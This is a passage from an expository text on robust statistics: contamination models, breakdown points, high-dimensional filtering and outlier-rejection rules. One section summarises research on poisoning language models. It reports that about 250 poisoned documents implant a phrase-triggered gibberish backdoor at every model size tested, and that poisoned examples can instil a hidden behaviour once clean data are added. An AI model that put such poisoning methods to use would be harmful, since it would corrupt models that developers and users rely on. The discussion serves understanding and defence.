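The unavoidable error is larger if the adversary can also choose which sound readings to remove. By replacing the coldest 10% with very warm ones, it moves the median to the level that 60% of sound readings fall below, an error of 0.25 degrees. The same argument about overlapping curves, with 1/2 + ε in place of 1/(2(1 − ε)), shows that no estimator can do better.

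| Contamination share ε | Unavoidable error, Huber's model | Unavoidable error if the adversary also chooses what to remove |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.025 |
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| 0.40 | 0.97 | 1.28 |

The errors are in standard deviations of a sound reading. They grow without bound as ε approaches one half, the median's breakdown point. For this problem, being able to remove readings matters more than being able to see them. The last column is the same whether or not the adversary has seen the sample, because Blanc and Valiant's oblivious adversary can thin out the cold readings in advance and reach the same limit.

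An agent can do better only if it knows more about the faults. If they fall equally often on either side of the true value, the median has no long-run bias. If the agent knows the exact form of G, as in Tukey's model, more data will usually bring the error toward zero. But this knowledge must come from a source other than the readings, since in the two rooms the readings fit both temperatures equally well.

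### Whether the share is what matters

All of these results measure corruption as the share of readings that are corrupted. If the number of corrupted readings stays the same while the data set grows, that share shrinks and so does the error. An experiment on language models shows that this reasoning can fail when an agent learns many things at once from the same data.

Researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Larger models received proportionally more text, about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and the researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on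 half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise. They trained each combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents three times.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest. The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as clear degradation. According to Anthropic, the smallest model ended at about 240 with 250 documents, and the larger ones at roughly 400 to 500. The smallest model, which had the highest share of poisoned text, was therefore,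 if anything, the least affected.

If the task had been to estimate a single average, a poisoned share of 0.00016% could have moved the median by only about two millionths of a standard deviation. But the models were also learning what text follows a particular phrase, and almost all of the evidence on that question was poisoned. Similarly, an agent with a million good temperature readings from the living room and five bad ones from the cellar will estimate the temperature of the house as a whole well but could be badly wrong about the cellar. This probably explains much of the result, though not why 250 documents were enough and 100 were not.

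The experiment used models of up to 13 billion parameters, which is small for a current model, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the effect would persist through realistic safety training. In a related experiment, they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened it, so the amount of clean data has some effect. When they adapted existing models to new tasks with 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data.

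The share of corrupted data still affects a model's overall quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on text with a larger share of corruption and measured their perplexity on clean text. They prove that if corruption changes the training objective smoothly, a small share ε shifts the model's parameters in proportion to ε. Because the uncorrupted model is at a smooth minimum of the error, the extra error grows as ε², so a tenth of the corruption causes a hundredth of the extra error. In their experiments, however, the damage followed a non-integer power of ε that varied with model size and training length. They attribute this to rare, extreme examples in the data, whose influence is not smooth.

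In other cases, neither the share nor the number of poisoned examples predicts the harm. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes sets of poisoned examples that had no visible effect on their own but taught a model a hidden behaviour when similar clean examples were added. In one experiment, the behaviour was answering in German, and it rose from 0% to 72% of the relevant test responses as the clean data grew to twenty times the poisoned data. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the contrast with clean examples lets the model connect the behaviour with whatever is distinctive about the poisoned ones. Unrelated clean data generally had much less effect, and a minimum number of poisoned examples was still necessary.

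An agent that relies on a bound on ε should therefore check how many of the observations relevant to each question it wants to answer could be corrupted. A low share of corrupted observations across the whole data set gives little reassurance about a question for which the agent has few observations.

### Faults with a shared cause

Huber's model also assumes that faults occur independently. Suppose a hundred seismometers record when a tremor arrives, and each has a 10% chance of recording the wrong time. If the faults are independent, the chance that more than half of the instruments are wrong is below one in 10²⁴, so the agent can safely rely on the median. Now suppose all the instruments take the time from one clock, which is wrong 10% of the time. On average, 10% of the readings are still corrupted, but one time in ten every reading is wrong by the same amount, and so the median is wrong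 by that amount.

Adding seismometers on the same clock does not help. A rejection rule does not help either, because the readings agree with each other. The oblivious and adaptive models allow corrupted readings to be coordinated, but they also assume that at most a share ε of the sample is corrupted, and a bad clock corrupts more than that. Random subsampling, which worked well against an adaptive adversary, fails for the same reason.

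Reliability here depends on the number of clocks. If the hundred seismometers take their time from five independent clocks, twenty to each, the agent can average each group and take the median of the five averages. The median is off by a clock's full error only if at least three clocks fail in the same direction. The chance that three or more fail in any direction is about 0.9%, far below 10% but far above one in 10²⁴.

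Weaker connections between errors also limit what an agent can learn. If each reading has error variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average of n readings is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

As n grows, the variance of the mean approaches σ²ρ rather than zero. With a correlation of only 0.05, the average of any number of readings is no more precise than the average of 20 independent ones. The readings may show no sign of this correlation. Hampel cites Harold Jeffreys's analysis of long series of careful measurements, in which the errors that looked closest to normally distributed were often markedly correlated.

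Even a rare shared cause can account for most joint failures. If three sensors each fail independently one time in a thousand, all three fail together one time in a billion. A common cause that disables all of them one time in 100,000 makes that outcome about 10,000 times as likely. The rinse before the Perpignan accident was a shared cause, and an engineer who had multiplied the sensors' failure rates would have greatly underestimated the risk. To estimate it properly, an agent has to know what its sensors share, such as a clock, a power supply or a maintenance crew, and it usually can't learn that from readings that agree.

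## How much corruption an estimate can survive

Once half the readings are corrupted, the median can be wrong by any amount. Statisticians call the smallest share of corrupted readings that can make an estimator fail this way its breakdown point, and they use it to compare estimators.

### The breakdown point of a small sample

Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point in his 1968 doctoral dissertation, and David Donoho and Peter Huber published a simpler version for finite samples in 1983. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, write that version as

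(1/n) × min{k : sup |T(x) − T(y)| = ∞}

Here x is the original sample of n observations, T is the estimator, and y can be any sample that differs from x in at most k observations. The breakdown point is therefore the smallest share of the data that an adversary must replace to move the estimate arbitrarily far.

Suppose a thermometer gives ten readings: 19.6, 19.7, 19.8, 19.9, 20.0, 20.0, 20.1, 20.2, 20.3 and 20.4 °C. Their mean is 20.0. If a fault adds 1,000 degrees to one reading, the mean rises by 100. A large enough fault in one reading can move the mean by any amount, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/10, or 1/n for n readings.

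The median of ten readings is the average of the fifth and sixth in sorted order. If an adversary replaces the four lowest readings with enormous ones, the fifth and sixth become 20.3 and 20.4, and the median rises only to 20.35. A fifth replacement makes the sixth value enormous, so the median's breakdown point is 5/10. A trimmed mean drops a fixed number of readings from each end and averages the rest. If it drops two from each end, it can survive two corrupted readings, but a third may stay in the average, so its breakdown point is 3/10.

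| Corrupted readings out of ten | Mean | Trimmed mean (two from each end) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no limit | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 2 | no limit | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 3 | no limit | no limit | 0.25 |
| 4 | no limit | no limit | 0.35 |
| 5 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The entries are the largest changes, in degrees, that an adversary can cause. (Some authors count the largest share an estimator tolerates instead. By that convention, which *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) follows, the mean scores 0 and this median 4/10.)

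The finite entries also matter, because a finite error can still harm an agent. In *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, Ke and Avella Medina (2026) define the smallest share of observations that can move an estimate by a chosen amount. For a change of 0.2 degrees, that share is 3/10 for both the median and the trimmed mean, although their ordinary breakdown points differ. They consider the ordinary breakdown point very pessimistic because it is based only on the worst contamination. For the median it can also be too lenient, since an estimate that moves by 0.35 degrees still counts as having survived. They apply the same idea to statistical tests, asking how many observations would have to change to reverse a conclusion.

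A high breakdown point can make an estimate less accurate when the data are uncorrupted. If those data are normally distributed, the median of a large sample needs about 57% more readings than the mean for the same accuracy. In *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, Huber (2002) thinks that insisting uncritically on a breakdown point near 50% is as foolish as uncritically using a procedure with one below 5%.

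### The influence function

Breakdown concerns disaster, but an agent whose data are mostly good may care more about what a little corruption does. The influence function measures this. Let T(F) be the value an estimator approaches with unlimited data from a distribution F, and let δₓ be a distribution that always gives the value x. The influence of contamination at x is

IF(x) = lim (as ε → 0) [T((1 − ε)F + εδₓ) − T(F)] / ε

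Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, describes the influence curve as essentially the first derivative of the estimator. For the mean, the curve's value at x is x minus the true mean, so it grows without limit as x moves away. For the median of normal data, it is about +1.25 standard deviations for any x above the centre and −1.25 for any x below, however far away x is.

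Multiplying the influence by ε gives an approximate error. With 1% corruption, the formula predicts that the median moves by at most 0.0125 standard deviations, and the exact figure is 0.013. With 40%, it predicts 0.5, about half the true figure of 0.97. The prediction fails because the influence function describes only very small amounts of corruption. *Universally Optimal Robustness-Efficiency Tradeoffs for a General Class of Minimum Divergence Estimators* (2026) gives this limitation as a reason to look at breakdown as well.

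John Tukey's sensitivity curve is a version for actual data. It measures the change in the estimate when one reading is added, multiplied by the new number of readings. Adding an eleventh reading of 31 °C to the ten above raises the mean from 20 to 21 °C, for a sensitivity of 11. The trimmed mean rises by 0.04 degrees, and it would rise by the same amount if the new reading were 3,100 °C.

The trimmed mean rises even though it drops the new reading, because it drops only two readings at the top. The new reading takes the place of 20.3, which now goes into the average. Trimming therefore limits a distant reading's influence without eliminating it. Huber recalls that Tukey wanted this effect but thought trimming was too drastic to produce it. Tukey instead proposed replacing the extreme values with the nearest remaining ones, a method he called Winsorizing. Statisticians found some years later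 that trimming already had the effect he wanted from Winsorizing.

### Why the limit is one half

If every reading goes up by five degrees, so do the mean, the trimmed mean and the median. No estimator that shifts with the data in this way can survive the corruption of half the data. One ambiguous sample is enough to prove this, and Davies and Gather give one.

Let the true readings x be 1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3. Suppose that an estimator T never moves by more than some finite amount B when an adversary replaces three of them. The adversary adds a large number λ to the last three, which gives

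1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.5 + λ, 1.8 + λ, 1.3 + λ

By assumption, the estimate from this mixed sample is within B of T(x). But the same mixed sample could have come from a room where all six true readings were higher by λ and the adversary had lowered the first three by λ. Because T shifts along with the data, its estimate from those true readings would be T(x) + λ, so by the same bound the estimate from the mixed sample must also be within B of T(x) + λ. If the adversary chooses λ = 3B, no estimate can be within B of both values.

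When half the readings in a sample are corrupted, you can't tell from the sample which half is real. With an odd number of readings, the median breaks down when slightly more than half are corrupted, such as 6 out of 11.

### What goes wrong without the symmetry

The limit disappears if estimators do not have to shift with the data. An agent that always answers "20 °C" has a breakdown point of 1, since no corruption can change its answer. Davies and Gather also construct a less trivial estimator, which computes an ordinary least-squares estimate from n observations and restricts it to the range from −n to n. It approaches the truth as data accumulate, and its breakdown point is 1 because it can never leave that range. With a thousand observations, though, a single corrupted one can push it to 1,000.

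We can therefore learn little from a breakdown point of 1 alone. Davies and Gather argue that comparing breakdown points seems useful only among estimators that respect the same symmetry. They also accept that an agent may have good reason to give up the symmetry. An agent that knows the room is between 0 and 40 °C can sensibly restrict its estimates to that range, which limits its error to 40 degrees. But if it does this by taking the mean of its readings and clipping the result to the range, a small share of corrupted readings will shift the estimate as much as before until the estimate reaches the edge of the range.

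The symmetry doesn't fully explain the median's behaviour either. If one reading in the mixed sample is 1.51 + λ instead of 1.5 + λ, the two halves no longer match exactly. One can then easily construct an estimator that shifts with the data and survives at this sample, but the median still fails there. Davies and Gather describe a more realistic case in which 99% of the data is plain noise and the rest lies very close to a straight line. An agent may well find the line. This is consistent with the one-half limit because that limit allows for corruption that imitates the real data.

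For some estimators, the breakdown point also depends on the sample. *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) gives the example of the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread equal to the median distance from the median. Its breakdown point is usually close to one half. But if five values in a sample of eleven are exactly 1.3, changing one more to 1.3 makes six of them identical, and the measured spread falls to zero. This counts as breakdown, so the breakdown point for that sample is 1/11. Repeated values like these are common in data from sensors that round their readings.

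Requiring more symmetry can lower the limit. In two dimensions, an agent might want its estimate to follow the data when they are stretched or rotated as well as shifted. Suppose a third of the data lies at each corner of an equilateral triangle. By symmetry, the estimate must be at the triangle's centre. If an adversary moves the data at one corner far away, the result is a stretched version of the same triangle, so the estimate must move to the new centre, which is also far away. Its breakdown point at this sample is therefore at most 1/3, and a similar arrangement in k dimensions gives an upper bound of 1/(k + 1).

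### Many dimensions

Agents often estimate thousands of numbers at once. Suppose each observation has 10,000 coordinates and 10% of observations are corrupted. The uncorrupted values are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate. If the agent takes the median of each coordinate, each median can be off by 0.14. These errors combine, by Pythagoras's theorem, to a distance of 0.14 × √10,000, or 14 standard deviations.

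Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) explain in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that for most natural extensions of the median to d dimensions, the error can grow in proportion to ε√d, where ε is the fraction of corrupted observations. The breakdown point does not reflect this growth, since the coordinate-by-coordinate median still breaks down only when half the observations are corrupted.

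An adversary can distort an estimate without using extreme values. A sound observation is about 100 standard deviations from the true mean, because small deviations add up over 10,000 coordinates. A corrupted observation that is one standard deviation too high in every coordinate is also 100 away, and no single coordinate looks strange. If a tenth of the observations are corrupted this way, the ordinary mean is off by 10 standard deviations and the coordinate-by-coordinate median by 14. Discarding the observations farthest from the centre would not help.

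Tukey proposed a median that accounts for every direction in space, and its error stays proportional to ε in any number of dimensions. But computing it is NP-hard, so no known method stays practical as the number of dimensions grows. In 2016, two groups found the first efficient alternatives for high-dimensional data. One was Diakonikolas, Kane and four co-authors, and the other was Lai, Rao and Vempala.

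### Filtering

The filtering method of Diakonikolas, Kane and their co-authors relies on the fact that corruption that shifts the mean also raises the variance. If a share ε of the observations moves the mean by a distance δ, those observations must lie on average δ/ε away in the direction of the shift. They therefore add at least about ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance in that direction. In the example above, a shift of 10 requires corrupted observations at a distance of 100, which raise the variance in that direction from 1 to about 900. Corrupted observations scattered in random directions would be harder to find, but their effects on the mean largely cancel, so the agent can leave them in.

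The agent starts by removing any observation at an absurd distance from the rest. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix, which records how much the data vary in every direction.
2. Find the direction with the largest variance (the top eigenvector of the matrix).
3. If that variance is close to what sound data would show, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each observation lies along that direction. Find a distance beyond which there are many more observations than the bell curve predicts, and remove or down-weight those observations.

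The fourth step will sometimes remove sound observations. In the basic version for normal data, fewer than a third of the observations removed are sound, so if 10% of the sample is corrupted, the sound observations removed make up at most about 5% of the sample. Another version removes observations at random, with a probability that increases with their distance along the suspicious direction. On average, it removes at least as many corrupted observations as sound ones.

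The agent can trust the estimate once the algorithm stops, because a large shift in the mean would still show up as extra variance. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) describes an implementation that stops when the largest variance in any direction is below 1 + 3ε log(1/ε), or about 1.7 for ε = 0.1. If the remaining corrupted observations are a tenth of the data and all sit in one place, they can shift the mean by only about 0.3 standard deviations, whether the data has ten dimensions or 10,000.

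For normal data with known variances, Diakonikolas and Kane bound the error by a constant times ε√log(1/ε), provided the number of observations is at least proportional to d/ε². If the agent knows only that the standard deviation in every direction is at most σ, the bound is a constant times σ√ε. Neither bound grows with the dimension, but the number of observations required does. With d = 10,000 dimensions and ε = 0.1 corruption, it is about a million times a constant. The first version of the method needed far more observations, and *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) reduced the requirement to nearly the minimum.

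Anderson and Phillips tested smaller datasets, including some with more dimensions than observations. In such datasets, chance alone produces large variances in some directions, and the usual stopping rule treats them as corruption. Anderson and Phillips therefore added a term based on √(d/n) to the threshold, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of observations. With this correction, the best method, which scores observations on several suspicious directions at once, often came close to the mean of the sound data alone, provided those data were roughly normal. The corrected methods also improved on the ordinary mean for some data from language and image models, although these data were harder to handle and need not be normal.

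The third step also assumes that the agent knows how much sound data should vary. If it doesn't, a large variance in one direction could come from coordinated corruption, or the latent quantities may vary more in that direction. *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (Oliveira, Rico and Thompson, 2026) analyses four methods that repeatedly reweight the data, computing the direction of largest variance once per step. When the covariance is known, or the variance is known to be equal in all directions, these methods reach the best possible error rate without being told how heavy the tails of the distribution are. When the covariance is unknown, an extra error proportional to √ε remains. There is evidence that no efficient method in a broad class can remove this error unless the number of observations grows with the square of the dimension.

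These reweighting methods also have a practical limit below one half. Their guarantees hold only if the agent trims less than a third of the data, and it has to trim slightly more than the share that is corrupted. Beyond a third, a method can settle on weights that no small change would improve but that are arbitrarily far from the best ones. Oliveira and colleagues saw the same threshold in experiments with all four methods.

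An agent that doesn't know ε also has trouble saying how accurate its estimate is. Luo and Gao worked out how much not knowing ε hurts in one dimension in 2026, and *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) extends the question to many dimensions.

### When most of the data are corrupted

If more than half of the observations are corrupted, no method can guarantee a single reliable answer, but the agent can still narrow down the possibilities. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) considers the case where only a share α of the observations is sound and the rest can be anything. Its method returns a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. For a mean, the list has about 1/α candidates, or about five if one observation in five is sound. The best candidate is within roughly σ/√α of the truth, ignoring a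 logarithmic factor.

The list can be short because a candidate is plausible only if a share α of the data could have come from a distribution centred on it. A simple version of the argument assigns each observation to its nearest candidate. If the candidates are far enough apart, few observations could belong to more than one, so each candidate receives at least α/2 of the data. There can therefore be at most 2/α candidates. Corrupted observations that gather away from the sound data create false candidates but leave the true one on the list. Those that mix with the sound data can bias the true candidate only a little.

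To choose from the list, the agent needs a trusted channel, which is a source of observations it can assume are free of the corruption it worries about. Charikar and colleagues estimate that choosing among m candidates takes about log m trusted observations. Sometimes one is enough. If two candidates are six standard deviations apart, a single trusted observation will be closer to the wrong one only if it deviates more than three standard deviations toward it along the line between them, which happens about 0.13% of the time.

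The trusted observations are too few to give an accurate estimate on their own. In 10,000 dimensions, the average of ten trusted observations is typically about 32 standard deviations from the truth. But those ten are enough to choose among five well-separated candidates, so the agent can use them to decide which part of the large untrusted data set to believe, then get a precise estimate from that part.

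The selected candidate is still only as good as the list. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) notes that in typical results of this kind the error depends on α but does not shrink as the number of trusted observations grows. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, show that a longer list can overcome this for normal data with known variances. To get within a distance r of the truth, measured in standard deviations, the list needs about

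exp(C log²(1/α) / r²)

candidates, where C is a constant. Chen and colleagues prove that no method can do much better, and the length does not depend on the dimension. The number of trusted observations needed to choose from the list doesn't either.

High accuracy requires a very long list, though. If a quarter of the data is sound and C is 1, the list has about 2,000 candidates for r = 0.5 and more than 10⁸⁰ for r = 0.1. The amount of untrusted data the algorithm needs grows exponentially with the length of the list, so for now the result mainly shows what is possible in principle.

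All of these methods assume that some of the untrusted data are sound. If a hundred seismometers take the time from one bad clock, α is zero, and the list may not contain the right answer. A few trusted observations timed by a different clock can reveal the problem if they lie far from every candidate, but trusted observations timed by the same clock will share its error and confirm the wrong answer.

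## What it costs to reject outliers by rule

Robust estimators such as the median keep every reading and limit how much any one reading can change the result. A rejection rule instead deletes readings beyond a stated distance from the rest, and the agent averages what remains. Rejection is older than robust statistics and still common, but scientists have argued about it for nearly two centuries.

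### The nineteenth-century dispute

In 1838 the German astronomer Friedrich Bessel wrote that he had never rejected an observation merely because it had a large residual, meaning that it was far from the fitted value. Anscombe recounts that Bessel gave every completed observation equal weight because he thought only such a strict rule could keep arbitrary choices out of his results.

The American mathematician Benjamin Peirce published the first probability-based criterion for rejecting outliers in 1852. It compares two probabilities. The first is the probability of all the errors if the doubtful readings are kept. The second is the probability of the remaining errors if those readings are rejected, multiplied by the probability of getting that many abnormal readings. The doubtful readings are rejected if the second probability is larger. Clerks at the US Coast Survey applied the criterion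 for years. William Chauvenet offered a simpler version in 1863. The analyst assumes a normal distribution, calculates the expected number of readings at least as extreme as the doubtful one in a sample of that size, and rejects the reading if that number is less than one half. This puts the cut-off at 1.96 standard deviations from the mean for ten readings and 3.48 for a thousand.

In 1856 George Airy, Britain's Astronomer Royal, objected that no rule for excluding observations could be based only on how much they disagree with one another. The formula for the probability of corruption supports his objection, because it also depends on the contamination share ε and the distribution of corrupted readings. Chauvenet's rule uses neither. Peirce's rule includes a probability of abnormal readings, but sets it equal to the share of readings being considered for rejection instead of estimating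 it from records of how often instruments fail.

Chauvenet's rule also often throws away good data. Each sound reading in a sample of n has a chance of 1/(2n) of falling beyond the cut-off, so about 40% of samples with no bad readings lose at least one reading, whatever their size. In 1884 Wright proposed a fixed cut-off of 3.37 standard deviations. It rejects fewer than one sound reading in a thousand, so he expected it to do little damage.

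### Premium and protection

By 1960 most statisticians were choosing cut-offs that would reject something from about one in twenty samples with no bad readings. Anscombe complained that nobody had explained this choice. A chemist who applies a rejection rule to every batch of measurements usually knows already that bad readings occur and wants to limit the harm, but statisticians were treating the rule as a significance test, a way to find out whether bad readings occur. Anscombe compared the rule to fire insurance. A householder considers the premium, the payout after a fire and the chance of a fire, but does not worry much about the chance if the premium is low and the cover is good.

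The cost, or premium, is the extra variance that the rule causes when every reading is sound. The protection is the error it avoids when some readings are not. Guttman and Smith (1969), in *Investigation of Rules for Dealing With Outliers in Small Samples*, write them as

premium = (Var(T) − Var(m)) / Var(m)

protection = (MSE(m) − MSE(T)) / MSE(m)

Here m is the ordinary mean, T is the estimate after applying the rule, and MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth.

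For a large normal sample with a known standard deviation and a cut-off of t standard deviations, Anscombe's premium is approximately

2tφ(t) + 2(1 − Φ(t))

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. At t = 3 this is 0.0266 + 0.0027, or about 2.9%. Only one sound reading in 370 lies that far out, but those few readings account for 2.9% of the total squared deviation, and deleting them shifts the mean at random. A cut-off of 3.14 costs 2%, and Wright's 3.37 costs 1%. At a cut-off of 2 the formula gives about 26%, though it is only a rough guide that low. Anscombe points out that rounding every reading to the nearest half a standard deviation also adds about 2% to the variance, and people commonly thought that negligible.

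Suppose an agent takes ten readings with a known standard deviation of 1 and rejects the most extreme one if it is more than 3 from the mean of all ten. Anscombe's approximate formulas give these results when one reading contains an additional error:

| Additional error in one reading | MSE of the ordinary mean | MSE with the rule | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.100 | 0.102 | −2% |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 15% |
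| 5 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 65% |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.11 | 90% |

The policy is well worth using against gross errors but helps little against moderate ones, because the rule catches an error of 3 less than 40% of the time. These figures assume a normal distribution and a known standard deviation. If the quantity being measured varies with a long tail on one side, the rule deletes valid readings mostly from that side, which biases the mean.

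### Masking

An agent usually has to estimate the standard deviation from the same readings it wants to check, and an outlier inflates that estimate. Anscombe calculated that, with three readings, an agent can keep the premium at 2% only if it rejects an extreme reading when it is more than 82 times as far from the middle reading as the other extreme is. Under this rule, which he called "utterly useless and absurd", a bad reading has an even chance of rejection only if its error is about 79 standard deviations.

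With more readings the difficulty shrinks but does not disappear. Call a reading's distance from the mean, divided by the estimated standard deviation, its score. If one reading is a distance d from the mean, the deviations of the other n − 1 must add up to −d. Their squares add up to the least when they are all equal, and the total of all the squares is then d² + d²/(n − 1). Dividing by n − 1 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of d√n/(n − 1), so no score can exceed

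(n − 1)/√n

In a sample of ten readings, no score can exceed 2.85, so an agent that rejects scores above 3 will never reject anything, even if one thermometer reading is a million degrees. It needs at least eleven readings before it can reject one. This matters in practice because *Outliers May Not Be Automatically Removed* (Karch, 2024) reports that scores of 2 and 3 are the most common cut-offs in psychology.

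Lowering the cut-off to 2 would catch a single wild reading among ten, but not two of them. Suppose the readings are −3, −2, −1, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 100 and 100. The mean is 20 and the standard deviation about 42, so the two readings of 100 have scores of only 1.9. Each hides the other by inflating the standard deviation, an effect statisticians call masking. Moving both to a million would not raise their scores above 1.9.

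Hampel took up the problem in *The Breakdown Points of the Mean Combined with Some Rejection Rules* (1985). The paper treats rejection followed by averaging as one combined procedure, which has a breakdown point like any other estimator. For a rule that removes the most extreme reading, recalculates and repeats, the arithmetic is short. If a share ε of a large sample sits together at a very distant value, each of those readings has a score of about √((1 − ε)/ε). That is above a cut-off of c only when

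ε < 1/(1 + c²)

The breakdown point is 10% for a cut-off of 3 and 20% for a cut-off of 2, compared with 50% for the median. Hampel thought real data usually contain 5–10% wrong values, which would leave the popular cut-off of 3 with almost no margin.

A rule that goes through the data only once is weaker still. If 998 readings are near zero, one is 50,000 and one is a million, the largest raises the standard deviation to about 32,000, so the rule keeps the reading of 50,000, which is only about 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. A second pass would remove it, but repeated passes risk removing sound readings too, because every deletion shrinks the estimated spread and makes the remaining readings look more extreme.

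Sometimes the residuals don't identify the faulty reading. Anscombe gives nine yields from an experiment with three rows, three columns and three levels of treatment. Eight lie between 4.9 and 6.4, and the ninth is 13.9. Once the analyst fits the effects of row, column and treatment, the readings 13.9, 6.4 and one of the 6.3s all have the same residual, more than four times its expected size. The model fits the rest equally well whichever of the three the analyst deletes. An impartial rule gives no basis for choosing among them, but the experimenter can choose 13.9 because it looks like a slip for 3.9, and deleting either of the other two would imply a negative yield for that plot.

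### Median-based rules and gradual down-weighting

The simplest way to avoid masking is to measure distance from the median and spread by the median absolute deviation. Dividing that deviation by 0.6745 makes it match the standard deviation for normal data. In the sample with two readings of 100, the median is 0.5 and the rescaled spread is about 3, so the two bad readings each score about 34.

Such a rule can still make the result depend on which side of a cutoff a doubtful reading falls. *Robust Statistics* (Analytical Methods Committee, Royal Society of Chemistry, 1989) illustrates this with 24 measurements of copper in wholemeal flour, in parts per million. Most are between 2 and 4, one is 5.28, and one is 28.95, perhaps because of a misplaced decimal point. The mean of all 24 is 4.28. At first 5.28 has a score of only 0.2, but once 28.95 is removed, its score rises to just over 3. Two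 standard outlier tests reject both readings, which lowers the mean to 3.11. Had the smaller outlier been 4.77, just below the cutoff of 4.80, the tests would have kept it and the mean would have been 3.19.

The committee recommends giving distant readings less weight instead of rejecting them. It uses Huber's method, in which a reading no more than 1.5 spreads from the current estimate gets full weight. A reading farther away gets a weight of 1.5 spreads divided by its distance from the estimate. The agent starts from the median, calculates the weighted mean, updates the spread and repeats until the estimate and spread stop changing. For the copper data, the final estimate is 3.205. The reading of 5.28 ends with about half weight and 28.95 with about 4%, and each affects the estimate as much as a reading of 4.22 would. Changing 5.28 to 4.77 would not change the estimate, nor would changing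 28.95 to 289.5.

This protection is also incomplete. If 28.95 should have been 2.895, correcting it would lower the weighted estimate to 3.146, so the slip still raises the estimate by about 0.06. An agent that can confirm the mistake should correct or delete the reading. Down-weighting seems better when the agent only suspects a mistake, because it prevents a small change in the data from causing a jump in the estimate.

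Deletion also makes the measurements look more consistent than they are. The variance of the copper readings is 28.1 with all of them included and 0.28 after the two rejections. The committee considers the first figure unfair to the method, but it considers the second a serious underestimate of the variation laboratories will meet in practice. A laboratory that reports only the second will be overconfident about its next measurement.

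With very few readings, robust methods can disagree with each other as much as rejection rules do. For the three values 2.9, 3.1 and 28.95, one version of the committee's method gives 3.22 and another gives 11.65. The first estimates the spread once, from the median, and in effect treats two readings as good and the third as an error. The second keeps updating the spread and treats all three as highly variable. Other data would be needed to show which is right.

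The committee also separates checking a reading from deleting it. It suggests checking copper readings above 4.53 against the laboratory's records, a limit lower than the point at which the tests would reject any reading. A false alarm then takes a few minutes to check, and no data are lost.

### Rules chosen after seeing the result

So far the agent has fixed its rule before looking at the result. If it looks first, it can produce a false result even by removing only faulty readings, because it chooses which readings to check. Suppose eight thermometers correctly read 20 °C and two faulty ones read 15 °C and 25 °C, so the mean is 20 °C. An agent that expects a warm room investigates the 15 °C reading, finds the fault and removes it, but doesn't check the 25 °C reading. Its data now contain one fewer error, but its estimate has risen to 20.6 °C.

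Researchers face the same temptation when they compare two groups. A test that wrongly finds a difference 5% of the time will do so more often if the researcher runs it with no exclusions, then with cut-offs of 3, 2.5 and 2, and publishes whichever version shows a difference. In simulations of response-time experiments, being free to combine several such choices raised the false-positive rate to 17%.

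Readers often can't tell whether a study has dropped outliers. *Outlier Removal and the Relation with Reporting Errors* (Bakker and Wicherts, 2014) compared psychology articles that reported removing outliers with articles that did not, and found no sign that the first group had weaker evidence. But in 41% of the articles that reported no removals, the sample size did not match the number implied by the statistical tests. Some of the missing values may have innocent explanations, but the comparison group probably included articles that had dropped data without reporting it, so the result is only weak evidence that removing outliers is harmless.

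An exclusion rule can favour a hypothesis even if the researcher never tries a second rule. *Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must be Blind to the Researcher's Hypothesis* (André, 2021) examined the common practice of applying a cut-off separately within each experimental condition. In simulated experiments and a re-analysis of existing data, the practice produced false-positive rates as high as 43%.

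Rejecting outliers separately in each group can widen a chance difference between the groups, because each group's limits are centred on its own mean. Say two groups of response times come from the same population, with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, but by chance their means are 505 and 495. With a cut-off of 2 standard deviations, the limits are 305 to 705 for the first group and 295 to 695 for the second. The rule would keep a response of 700 in the slower group but reject it in the faster one, and do the opposite with a response of 300. It also shrinks the spread within each group, which makes the difference look more significant.

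André recommends making exclusions blind to the hypothesis, for example by applying one set of limits to the pooled data from all conditions. Some physicists go further and use blind analysis. In one form, a computer adds the same secret constant to every measurement. The differences between readings stay the same, so the analysts can still look for faults and decide what to exclude, but they can't see whether a choice moves the result toward the value they hope for. They remove the constant only after finalizing the analysis. When the result is a difference between groups, hiding the group labels has the same effect.

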